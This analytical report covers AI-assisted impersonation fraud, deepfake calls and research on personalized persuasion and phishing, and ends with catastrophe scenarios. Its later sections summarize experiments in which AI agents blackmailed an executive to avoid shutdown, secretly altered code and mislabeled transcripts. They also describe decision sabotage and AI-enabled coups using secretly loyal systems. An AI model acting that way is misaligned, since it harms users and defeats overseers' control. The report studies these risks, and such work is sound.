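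After breaking into a computer, the hackers took over the owner's messaging accounts and invited the owner's contacts to a video meeting. Each contact joined a fake meeting site and saw video of the owner, which the hackers had secretly recorded through a webcam. The hackers then faked a technical fault and offered help, but following their instructions installed malicious software. This gave the hackers new accounts, messages and recordings. *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* (Matthews, 2026) explains that each victim could lead to more targets.

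The FBI seized a library of more than 900 recordings that were genuine footage of real people, although The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) refers to deepfake video calls in its headline. The hackers showed recorded video of the friend and wrote the instructions in the friend's name. The pretended fault may also have helped explain why the friend wasn't responding normally on screen.

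Stolen chat histories gave the hackers private material that the targets' public profiles would not contain. The FBI says they could use it to write custom messages for especially valuable contacts, based on earlier conversations. This tailored influence comes closer to using a detailed personal profile than anything in the other cases. But the typical invitation was to "catch up", discuss working together or talk about investments. The hackers apparently found that most people would accept an ordinary invitation from a friend's account.

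An invitation sent from a friend's account also passes many of the checks a recipient would normally make. It comes from the right number and appears below years of genuine conversation. A message from Wong Hong Kuan's supposed Proton address had neither advantage, so the scammers in Singapore had to rely on official documents and a formal meeting instead.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime, and its report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. People filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of about $893 million. The amounts compare with other categories as follows:

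| Complaints filed in 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All online crime | $20.9 billion |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion |
| Government impersonation | $798 million |
| Any crime, with AI mentioned | $893 million |
| Investment fraud, with AI mentioned | $632 million |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, or takes over that person's account, to obtain a payment. The figures for particular crimes come from an FBI brochure, and those for AI-assisted investment fraud from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

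Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2 percent of the million that the center received and about 4 percent of the losses, according to totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Most of the money lost in the AI-related complaints went to investment fraud, and the remaining $261 million covers every other kind of crime. Even if all $261 million was lost to business email compromise and government impersonation, it would be only about 7 percent of the $3.8 billion that people reported losing to those two frauds. Impostors who pose as executives and officials therefore take a great deal of money without their victims mentioning AI.

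Complaints that don't mention AI may still have involved it. As PPC Land explains, the $893 million covers only complaints that refer to AI. Victims won't mention it if they don't know that the voice on the telephone was synthetic or that a language model wrote the email. Many victims also don't report the crime. The FBI acknowledged that its figure may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes it as a minimum.

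However, the figure measures how much money people lost in crimes in which they noticed or suspected AI, and the damage that AI caused could be lower. Some victims may blame AI for an ordinary trick. The figure also includes the whole loss whenever a complaint mentions AI, even if the criminal only used it to correct grammar and the victim would have paid anyway. It doesn't separate voice clones from fake photographs or chatbots, or show how often the person impersonated was an official.

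One large fraud can double or triple Britain's annual losses to chief-executive fraud without any change in how common the crime is. Heaton quotes the banking association UK Finance, which recorded losses of £3.3 million to this type of fraud in the first half of 2026, more than twice the earlier level. People lost far more, £18.7 million, to fraudsters who posed as suppliers and gave them new bank details. The British company in the New York indictment allegedly lost $11.6 million, more than twice the national total for chief-executive fraud in those six months.

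### How much did the impostors model anyone?

There is no public evidence that the impostors in any of these cases used a digital twin or forecast how a particular target would respond. They mostly needed to know who had authority over the target, who would expect to hear from whom, and what subject would justify a call. An organization chart and a contact list can supply much of this.

Cost probably doesn't explain why they did so little, since profiles from an agent like Chen and colleagues' would cost a trivial amount compared with $129 million. Other possible reasons are that such agents are newer than much of the alleged fraud and that an accounts clerk leaves less public material than a professor. But the personal details an agent could find, such as a clerk's former employers, would add little to an instruction that seems to come from the chief executive.

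A profile might be more useful when a failed attempt has serious consequences. An intelligence service with only one chance to deceive a particular foreign minister needs a higher success rate than a fraudster who targets thousands of companies. The service could use private messages to learn which subjects two ministers discuss and what they already know about each other. The FaceStealer hackers had private messages between friends and colleagues, but used them to steal cryptocurrency, not to change a minister's policy.

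Investigators may also have missed some modeling. A language model could have written the emails in the New York case or suggested what the false Kuleba should ask, and the recordings would not necessarily reveal it. The Justice Department did not name the tools that the accused allegedly used. There is better evidence that these deceptions could work without a behavioral model than that nobody tried one.

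### Did the fakes or the circumstances do the work?

Older frauds are a useful comparison because the criminals had no voice clones. Around 2016, Fox News carried a report about Israeli suspects who allegedly phoned European companies, posed as senior executives and ordered transfers. The same trick had cost companies around the world an estimated $1.8 billion in two years. From 2015, another group posed as the French defense minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people to help pay secret ransoms for hostages. One of the impostors appeared on video calls in a silicone mask. The group took tens of millions of euros with a story much like the one used in Singapore, in which a minister urgently needs private money and promises that the state will repay it.

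Authority and secrecy were therefore enough to deceive some people before AI could copy a voice. The Singapore case also suggests that a flawless copy isn't necessary, since the footage had visible faults and the victim still paid. The false Kuleba apparently looked and sounded much more convincing but failed, so the quality of the copy does not seem to have decided the result in these two cases.

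But the cases differ too much for this to be a clean test. Cardin had staff with him and could end the call without losing anything, whereas the man in Singapore had promised secrecy and believed that his government needed him. A businessman and the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee also have different experience of foreign ministers. The Arup employee's change of mind is evidence that the fake helped the deception, and the New York group's willingness to make video calls when an email would have been easier may be too.

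The frauds relied on different circumstances. The FaceStealer hackers rarely needed authority, because targets trusted messages from a friend's account. The New York group allegedly knew little about relationships beyond who worked for whom, and relied on rank and secrecy. The Singapore scammers used rank, secrecy and trust. Each method gives the target a reason not to check, because the request comes from the top, the matter is confidential, or the sender is an old friend.

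Checking exposed the deception in each case where the public knows how it ended. The victim in Singapore contacted the real Secretary, the Arup employee asked head office, and Cardin's staff asked the State Department. Only Cardin's office checked before the impostor got what he wanted. None of them relied on spotting a technical flaw in the picture or sound.

The New York group's records might allow a better test. With thousands of targets, some people presumably received only an email, while others also received a call from the false executive. A much higher payment rate among those called may reflect the copied voice, but it could also arise because the group probably called only people who had already replied, who were more likely to pay anyway. A fair test would compare employees who had responded to the email in the same way, some of whom then heard a clone and others an ordinary stranger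 claiming to speak for the chief executive.

### The cases that nobody reports

The known frauds against companies mostly succeeded, while the best-documented approaches to senior officials mostly failed. The way cases come to light could produce this pattern even if officials are no harder to deceive. A company that sends $5 million to a criminal will eventually notice the loss, but a foreign minister who tells someone impersonating Rubio what his government will accept in a trade negotiation may go on believing that he spoke to Rubio, since no money is missing.

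Impersonation could succeed much more often than the known cases suggest, if failures are more likely to become public than successes. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but an example with invented numbers shows the possible effect. If impostors approach 100 officials and obtain useful information from 20 of them, and the public learns of 60 percent of the failures but only 5 percent of the successes, it will hear of 48 failures and one success. The apparent success rate will be about 2 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

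In September 2023 two Russian pranksters, one of them posing as the head of the African Union Commission, spoke by telephone with Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister. She talked frankly about European fatigue with the war in Ukraine. The public learned of the call at the start of November, when the pranksters published the recording and her office acknowledged that it had been deceived. The pranksters wanted an audience, but an intelligence service that obtained the same remarks would have good reason to conceal how it got them.

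Even investigators can be slow to see how long a campaign has been running. In its first public warning about impersonated officials, the FBI dated the activity from April 2025, but seven months later the bureau had traced it back to 2023. In several of the FaceStealer cases, the hackers broke into a computer and then waited months, sometimes more than a year, for the balances to grow before stealing the cryptocurrency. Those victims found out because the hackers eventually took their money, and they might still not know if the hackers had only wanted to read their messages.

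## Does knowing the target make persuasion work better?

The impostors in these cases used little personal knowledge, so the cases don't show whether better profiles would have made more of the frauds succeed. Experiments provide better evidence, because researchers can give a language model information about some people and withhold it for others. In arguments about policy, personal information has usually added little to AI's persuasiveness. It has helped more in deceptive emails, though less than the headline figures suggest.

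### What AI achieves without a profile

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues by text with AI models or human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first experiment, AI raised agreement about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3 points.

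The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

This comparison doesn't show whether knowing the listener helps. To find out, researchers must have the same model argue for the same position with two randomly assigned groups, and give it personal data about only one group. They can also check whether giving the model someone else's profile works just as well.

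### The same model, with and without personal data

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 Americans had short debates with another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7 percent higher than in debates between two people (95 percent interval 26 to 161 percent). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information, because the opponent also changed from a person to GPT-4.

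That figure combines the effect of using AI with the effect of the data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.3 percent compared with human debaters, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives 1.50, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 50 percent. If half the listeners would have reached a given level of agreement without the data, about 60 percent would reach it with the data. A direct test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.04, which implies a 95 percent interval for the increase in odds from roughly 2 to 120 percent, so the data probably helped, but the effect may have been very small.

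*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the published version of the study for an 81.2 percent increase over "a persuader operating without personalization data", and says there is a consensus that personalization is decisive. The paper's experiment personalizes every persuasive text, so it can't measure what personalization adds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) more accurately describes the findings as conflicting.

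Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In some conversations, the model received the person's initial rating of the issue and their written reasons for it. The researchers also trained some models on such data together with nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Averaged over all these methods, personal data added 0.43 points out of 100 (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Other changes had larger effects:

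| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times more computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies that a second model predicts will persuade | 2.32 for open models, 0.63 for commercial ones |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94 for GPT-4o, 3.60 for GPT-4.5 |

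Across persuasion strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. The gain from personal data was therefore about the same as that associated with one or two extra claims.

Studies of single messages have produced mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which ChatGPT's messages had significantly more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report that tailoring political messages to demographic facts did not make them more persuasive. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and suggest their result may be a lower bound. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, persuasive messages mostly shifted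 attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor conversation was demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message.

Combining the published studies doesn't help much yet in answering this question. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of data doesn't explain why Salvi's effect was larger than Hackenburg's. The models in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments received people's own reasons for their views, which seem more useful than age and employment status, yet personalization increased their persuasiveness less. Psychological profiles may work better than demographic facts, as Matz's results suggest, but researchers would have to test both in one experiment to be sure.

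The length of the conversation may explain part of the difference. In the debates, Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It had room for very few arguments, so a profile could have helped it choose among them. Hackenburg's conversations averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes, so a model without a profile could make many arguments and learn people's objections from their replies. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the results of the single-message studies also conflict.

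Researchers also measure different outcomes, with some asking people how persuasive a message seems and others tracking changes in opinion or behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they gave to charity. A tailored letter might similarly please Anna Keller without changing her vote.

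Evidence on actual giving is also mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. If a wrong profile reduces donations as much as a correct one increases them, tailoring is worthwhile only when the profile is right more than half the time.

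Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement. In Salvi's study, changes in agreement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 150 debates in each group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 1.2 × √(2/150), or 0.14. On this four-point range, that is 3.5 points out of 100, eight times the effect that Hackenburg's team found. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect such a small effect, and any significant result it does produce is likely to be an overestimate. The larger experiments are therefore the better guide to what personal data adds in a policy conversation.

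These experiments tested models available by May 2025. 2026 models are persuasive enough to beat expert debaters, but that comparison didn't vary the personal data, so it doesn't show whether stronger models make better use of a profile. All the profiles in the experiments were also thin compared with an intelligence file or the psychological detail GoLaxy's documents describe.

### Tailored phishing

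Deception needs a separate test because it can work without changing the target's mind about any policy. A phishing email imitates a legitimate message to get the recipient to open a link or reveal information, and researchers can count how many people click.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that sent test emails to 101 volunteers, who were recruited around universities and expected targeted marketing. For one group, an AI system collected public information about each person and wrote them an individual email. In that group 54 percent clicked, compared with 12 percent of a group that received an ordinary spam email.

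The tailored emails were also better written than the spam, so personal knowledge may not explain the difference. Everyone in a third group received the same email, which human experts had written to suit students and researchers in general, with the recipient's name added. It got clicks from 54 percent, the same rate as the roughly 25 individually tailored emails. But with groups this small, either true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 73 percent, so the study can't rule out a sizable benefit from tailoring.

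A larger trial found a clearer benefit. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Small open models wrote the tailored emails using public web pages, for about three cents each. Ten percent of people who received a tailored email clicked, compared with 3.7 percent for a generic AI-written email and 4.1 percent for a generic human-written one.

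This near-tripling overstates the effect of tailoring. Only people with public information online received tailored emails, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. The two groups may differ in their jobs or in how often they read email. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of the people who had public information:

| Public information about the recipient | Clicked the tailored AI email | Clicked the generic AI email |
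|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% |

The average click rate across the three rows was 10.4 percent for tailored emails and 6.8 percent for the generic one. (The earlier figure of 10.0 percent also counts emails that never arrived.) Tailoring increased clicks by about half, but the generic figures come from only about 300 people, so it could have barely increased clicks or nearly doubled them. The emails also differed in subject. The generic one asked people to complete a survey, while many tailored ones were about conferences or research.

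Officials most resemble the people in the last row, for whom tailoring gained less than one percentage point. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material about a person, their emails included fewer concrete details from it. A human researcher with the same kind of material spent seven minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen people, and 24.2 percent of the recipients clicked. The public information was therefore more useful than the models' results suggest, and stronger models might make better use of it.

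It is uncertain whether politicians would react as university employees did. Czybik and colleagues mention an earlier project that generated tailored phishing emails for more than 600 members of the British Parliament, but its author never sent them.

Personal details make a message more persuasive only if they fit the recipient. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. The first level used only the person's workplace, and the fourth added their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project. Each additional level raised the odds that people said they would click by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from the first level to the fourth (1.28³ = 2.1). If 20 percent said they would click on the least detailed email, about 34 percent would say so for the most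 detailed one.

These were stated intentions from people who knew the emails were fake, but their explanations are still informative. They said that correct details about their work made an email believable, while wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. Chen and colleagues' profiling agent was 93 percent accurate, so if its errors were independent, an email that used five of its facts would contain at least one mistake about 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.93^5).

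### Trying a message on a digital twin

A lobbyist could write ten letters to Keller, show them to her digital twin and send the one it rates highest. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twins can predict such ratings. The data came from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Each smoker's twin received their profile and seven of their ratings, then predicted the other three.

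On a five-point scale, the best twins were exactly right 45 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the question. Models without the person's earlier ratings reached at most 39 percent, and conventional statistical methods reached 38 percent. With the ratings grouped into negative, neutral and positive, the twins were right 66 to 75 percent of the time.

Some of this improvement may have come from learning how generously each person rates messages. A smoker who has called seven messages "very good" will probably say the same of the eighth, but predicting that doesn't help anyone choose between messages. The researchers could have checked for this by including a baseline that always predicts the person's average rating, but they didn't.

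The lobbyist needs to know which letter will work best on Keller. Digital twins have been poor at the similar task of predicting who will respond to a change in wording, and Keller hasn't rated seven earlier letters for a twin to learn from. Even an accurate prediction of her rating would not be a forecast of her vote, just as a smoker can find a message helpful and go on smoking. A twin could still help the lobbyist discard a letter that would annoy most ministers, since that requires no knowledge of Keller herself.

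A record of past dealings may be more useful than a description of the person. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which a computer-controlled travel agent repeatedly recommends hotels to a human player, who gains from accepting only if the hotel is good. Their methods predicted between 77.5 and 80.1 percent of players' choices. Both the text of the current hotel review and the player's history with the agent mattered, because a player the agent has misled may discount the same praise next time. The researchers modeled players in general, not named individuals, but the result suggests that Keller's response to a lobbyist may depend heavily on whether the lobbyist's last briefing proved accurate.

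### From volunteers to officials

Most participants in the persuasion experiments were paid volunteers with little at stake. Keller has advisers who check claims, years of experience with lobbyists and a party that expects her vote. She may already have promised that vote to someone.

Familiarity with an issue seems to make people harder to move. In Salvi's debates, the odds that participants would change their opinion in either direction fell by about 73 percent for each additional point of public familiarity with the topic, on a five-point scale. But knowledge does not protect people completely. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Even the more knowledgeable group probably knew far less about the issue than a minister knows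 about her own department.

Keller's lack of time could weaken AI persuasion, because AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information and she won't spend a quarter of an hour reading 300-word replies. But it could also make a profile of her more useful. A lobbyist who has only three sentences to persuade her must choose one argument, and a profile might help him choose it. Salvi's result with very short replies is consistent with this second possibility but doesn't establish it.

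In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which could backfire with her advisers. An adviser who finds a false figure in one letter may distrust everything else from the same sender.

A gain of 0.43 points can be valuable to a campaign that contacts a million voters, since adding their data to a prompt costs little. It is worth almost nothing to someone who needs a single vote, unless the person casting it is very close to changing her mind. A small average could also result from larger effects on a few people. If tailoring moved one person in twelve by five points and had no effect on the others, the average gain would be about 0.42. The lobbyist would still need to know whether Keller was one of the people affected.

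The experiments also tested only arguments, not offers. Someone who learns from a profile that Keller badly wants a railway line for her district can offer to support it in return for her vote. Personal knowledge may help much more with deciding what to offer an official than with deciding how to phrase an argument.

### Staff and their chatbots

Much of what reaches Keller passes through her staff first. Aides usually have less public information online than ministers do, but this may not protect them. In the German university trial, people with little public information clicked on tailored emails twice as often as people with a lot.

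The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports that aides in the U.S. Congress use chatbots to draft speeches, amendments and replies to constituents. Both chambers allow members and staff to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for official work. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses, and staff use about half of them. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives.

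A company that controlled such a chatbot could try to slant its answers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters who used a specially built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations compared with those of people who used an unmodified assistant. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

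The effect was small partly because the assistant mentioned basic income to only 60 percent of the group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. If the slant affected only those people, their opinions moved by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034/0.60), still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

A legislative aide working on a housing bill would give a slanted chatbot more opportunities to persuade, because the aide would ask about housing all day. A second test by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented social media favorably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Neither test varied the information the assistant had about its users,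 so the effect of personal data in such a setting is still unclear.

A chatbot can also influence an office without changing anyone's opinion. One congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. If a chatbot leaves a well-qualified critic off the list, the staff may never think of inviting that person, and a survey of their attitudes would not detect the effect. The Inquirer's article describes no case of anyone slanting a chatbot to do this.

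Office chatbots can also collect private material that public profiles lack. One aide loaded years of text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, what he had pitched them, and which pitches they had accepted. Another said his office was exploring how to give a chatbot a lawmaker's past statements so it could write in the lawmaker's voice. A lobbyist with a database like the first aide's could have a record of dozens of attempts to persuade Keller and how each went.

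## Could this contribute to a catastrophe?

A lobbyist who used such a record to win Anna Keller's vote might save a power plant, which would not be a catastrophe. AI developers set much higher thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". No known impersonation fraud has reached even OpenAI's threshold, the lower of the two.

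A behavioral model or imitation of a decision-maker could contribute to a catastrophe only if someone used it to change a decision about war or about who controls a government or powerful AI. Published arguments describe false messages in a military crisis, the gradual steering of a few key officials, and an AI system that manipulates people for its own purposes. There is no public record of any of these causing a catastrophe, so the arguments rest on scenarios, near misses and laboratory tests.

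### A false order or warning in a crisis

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the alarm was false, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), Erin Dumbacher cited the incident as a precedent in a Foreign Affairs essay, where she argued that deepfakes could create false signals of an opponent's intentions. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* adds that she was especially worried about combining convincing fakes with automated warning systems. In the essay, she urges nuclear states to keep humans in control of early warning.

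In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer warning of an American missile attack. Human judgment was the safeguard in that case, but deepfakes are designed to deceive humans. If Petrov had also heard a faked intercept of an American general discussing the attack, he might have believed the warning. The forger would have needed a voice clone and a script that a Soviet officer would find credible, but not a model of how the general made decisions.

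Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased risk of nuclear escalation* (2026), an excerpt from a longer essay, describes two ways fakes could do harm. One convincing report of an unlikely event can trigger a decision with enormous consequences, because such reports carry disproportionate weight. A flood of merely plausible reports can also overwhelm analysts, who must treat each one as potentially meaningful. If a team has 30 minutes and needs six minutes to dismiss each false lead, five leads use up all its time. Flooding analysts requires no knowledge of any individual.

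People have already tried to use false messages in war. In March 2022, hackers used a Ukrainian news site to show a deepfake of President Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to surrender. He quickly answered with a genuine video, and the army fought on. Byman, Gao and colleagues warned in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any party to a conflict can now fake realistic audio, video and text from its opponent's leaders.

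In October 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues, in an article summarized by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), that Vladimir Putin promoted the allegation with deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance his own possible use of a nuclear weapon. Russia's defense minister also made the claim himself in phone calls to several NATO counterparts. Confirming his identity would not have shown them that the claim was false.

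A false order is harder to use than a false warning because it has to reach someone who can carry it out, and that person has to act before anyone checks it. Nuclear forces authenticate launch orders with codes, and more than one person takes part in a launch, so sounding exactly like the president isn't enough. A non-nuclear unit that has lost contact with its headquarters may have weaker checks, although a mistake by one unit would usually do less damage.

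Authentication confirms who gave an order, but not whether that person's reasons were sound. A president who believes a false warning can give an order that passes authentication. Most government decisions need several people, but an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The president would still hear from advisers, and a false warning would have to be consistent with what satellites and radar showed.

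A behavioral model could help a deceiver choose a story that a particular leader would find believable, or a moment when the leader was likely to act quickly. But the deceiver would have no good way to test the model's predictions, because the leader's choice would depend on secret intelligence, advice in closed meetings and events that had not yet happened. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, AI models wrongly predicted restraint from opponents whose behavior changed under a deadline.

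The same weakness is dangerous even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a government uses a digital twin of a foreign president to predict whether he will back down, and the twin predicts with high confidence that he will. If officials trust the prediction, they may press harder than they otherwise would. The twin could do this damage even if it had no knowledge specific to the president, as long as officials believed it did.

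### Steering a few officials over time

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most developed argument about AI and seizures of power. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup, including in an established democracy. In their summary of the same title, they name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try.

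The argument starts from the fact that even dictators now depend on other people. A general needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a president needs civil servants who will carry out decisions. These people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
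- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on, such as military robots.
- A few insiders could keep for themselves AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack.

Only the last of these involves persuasion, as one of four abilities. Someone who replaces soldiers with obedient machines doesn't need to know what any soldier thinks. Knowledge of individuals would therefore matter most in a period when AI had become very persuasive but people still held the important posts. Davidson and colleagues are writing about systems that surpass top human experts, so the weakness of today's digital twins doesn't refute their argument.

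In such a period, a faction might try to influence the army chief, the head of the election authority and a few judges. It would need contact with them for months or years, perhaps by supplying the AI assistants their offices use. The faction could learn from each exchange what a person responded to, and build a record of successful and failed persuasion that a public profile lacks. An assistant could influence decisions without winning any arguments, by choosing which reports an official read first.

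Needing several people to cooperate is a serious obstacle. If a plan requires three officials, and the faction has an independent 20 percent chance of winning over each, the chance of getting all three is 0.8 percent (0.2³). The obstacle is smaller if all three rely on the same assistant or trust the same adviser, since whatever misleads one may mislead the others. If they always responded alike, the chance would be 20 percent. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make it less likely that one supplier could influence everyone.

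With more time, the faction can learn more about the officials, but events are also more likely to upset the plan. A judge may retire, a minister may lose an election, or a scandal may change what the army chief can safely do. Officials also hear from families, colleagues and rivals whom the faction doesn't control. Velez and colleagues' eight-week test of a slanted chatbot also provides little support for the idea of steady hidden influence, although its participants were ordinary voters rather than officials.

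The decision also has to be hard to reverse. If someone steers Keller into closing a plant, the next government may be able to reopen it or build another. But granting emergency powers, or putting one company in charge of a country's military AI, could remove the institutions that would correct the mistake.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem of insiders with exclusive access. It recommends that companies whose AI can automate or dramatically speed up research use controls and monitoring to limit the ability of all employees, including the chief executive, to get around the rules on internal use. Anthropic presents this as an ambitious recommendation for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow it unconditionally on its own.

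### An AI system with its own aims

An AI system could also use what it knows about a person without any human telling it to. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which models from several companies, acting as autonomous agents in a simulated workplace, sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In the best-known scenario, the model used private information about an executive as leverage. The researchers invented the people and companies and designed the situations to put pressure on the models.

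These tests show that a model can recognize compromising information and choose to use it, but not how a real executive would respond. The model needed only one damaging fact, far less than a behavioral model of the executive would contain. Someone who has such a fact about Keller doesn't need to know how she weighs evidence about reactors.

In more recent simulations by Lynch and colleagues, models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. An official might find mislabeling harder to notice than blackmail, because it involves no threat. If Keller's assistant labeled every engineer's warning about the plant "low priority", she could make the wrong decision without hearing any false arguments.

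Anthropic considers a version of this possibility in one of its risk reports, which has a section on "decision sabotage within major governments". METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, lists this as one of eight ways Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6 or similar models could increase the risk from sabotage. Anthropic's July 2026 policy says that the danger from AI with harmful aims will probably be greatest inside AI companies in the near term, and may later extend to systems that governments use.

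To cause a catastrophe, the system would need an aim that conflicted with its users' interests, access to sensitive information, influence over an important decision and the ability to avoid detection. Google DeepMind tests for some of the skills involved. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that a model would need basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm through sabotage, including sabotage of decisions. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of 11 tests of situational awareness and one of four tests of stealth. These results are reassuring about a 2025 model, but the strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable.

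Unlike an outside impostor, an AI assistant might already have an official's messages and calendar, and the official would have invited it to give advice. But its operator can record everything it writes, which a human confidant would never allow.

### Why fraud statistics don't transfer

Impersonation fraud can succeed on a large scale even if each attempt is unlikely to work, so its success doesn't show that impersonation would work on the few officials whose decisions could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a method succeeds in 1 percent of independent approaches. Someone who makes 1,000 approaches can expect about ten successes, but someone who needs one particular official and can make only five has a 4.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^5).

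A failed approach may also end the campaign. If each failure has a 30 percent chance of alerting the official's staff, who then block further attempts, the chance of success over five approaches falls to 2.7 percent.

Three changes would make the attacker's position much stronger. The attacker could make many contacts that nobody notices, accept any of a large number of officials as a target, or find a method with a higher success rate. The following figures are illustrative and treat each approach as independent:

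| Campaign | Success rate per approach | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Five approaches to one official | 1% | 4.9% |
| Five approaches, each failure with a 30% chance of ending the campaign | 1% | 2.7% |
| 100 unnoticed approaches to one official | 1% | 63% |
| One approach to each of 200 officials, any of whom would do | 1% | 87% |
| Five approaches to one official | 20% | 67% |

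An intelligence service that wants confidential information from any of 200 legislators is much more likely to succeed than someone who needs one president to make one decision. Repeated contact could be even more useful than the table suggests, because the attacker can learn from each reply.

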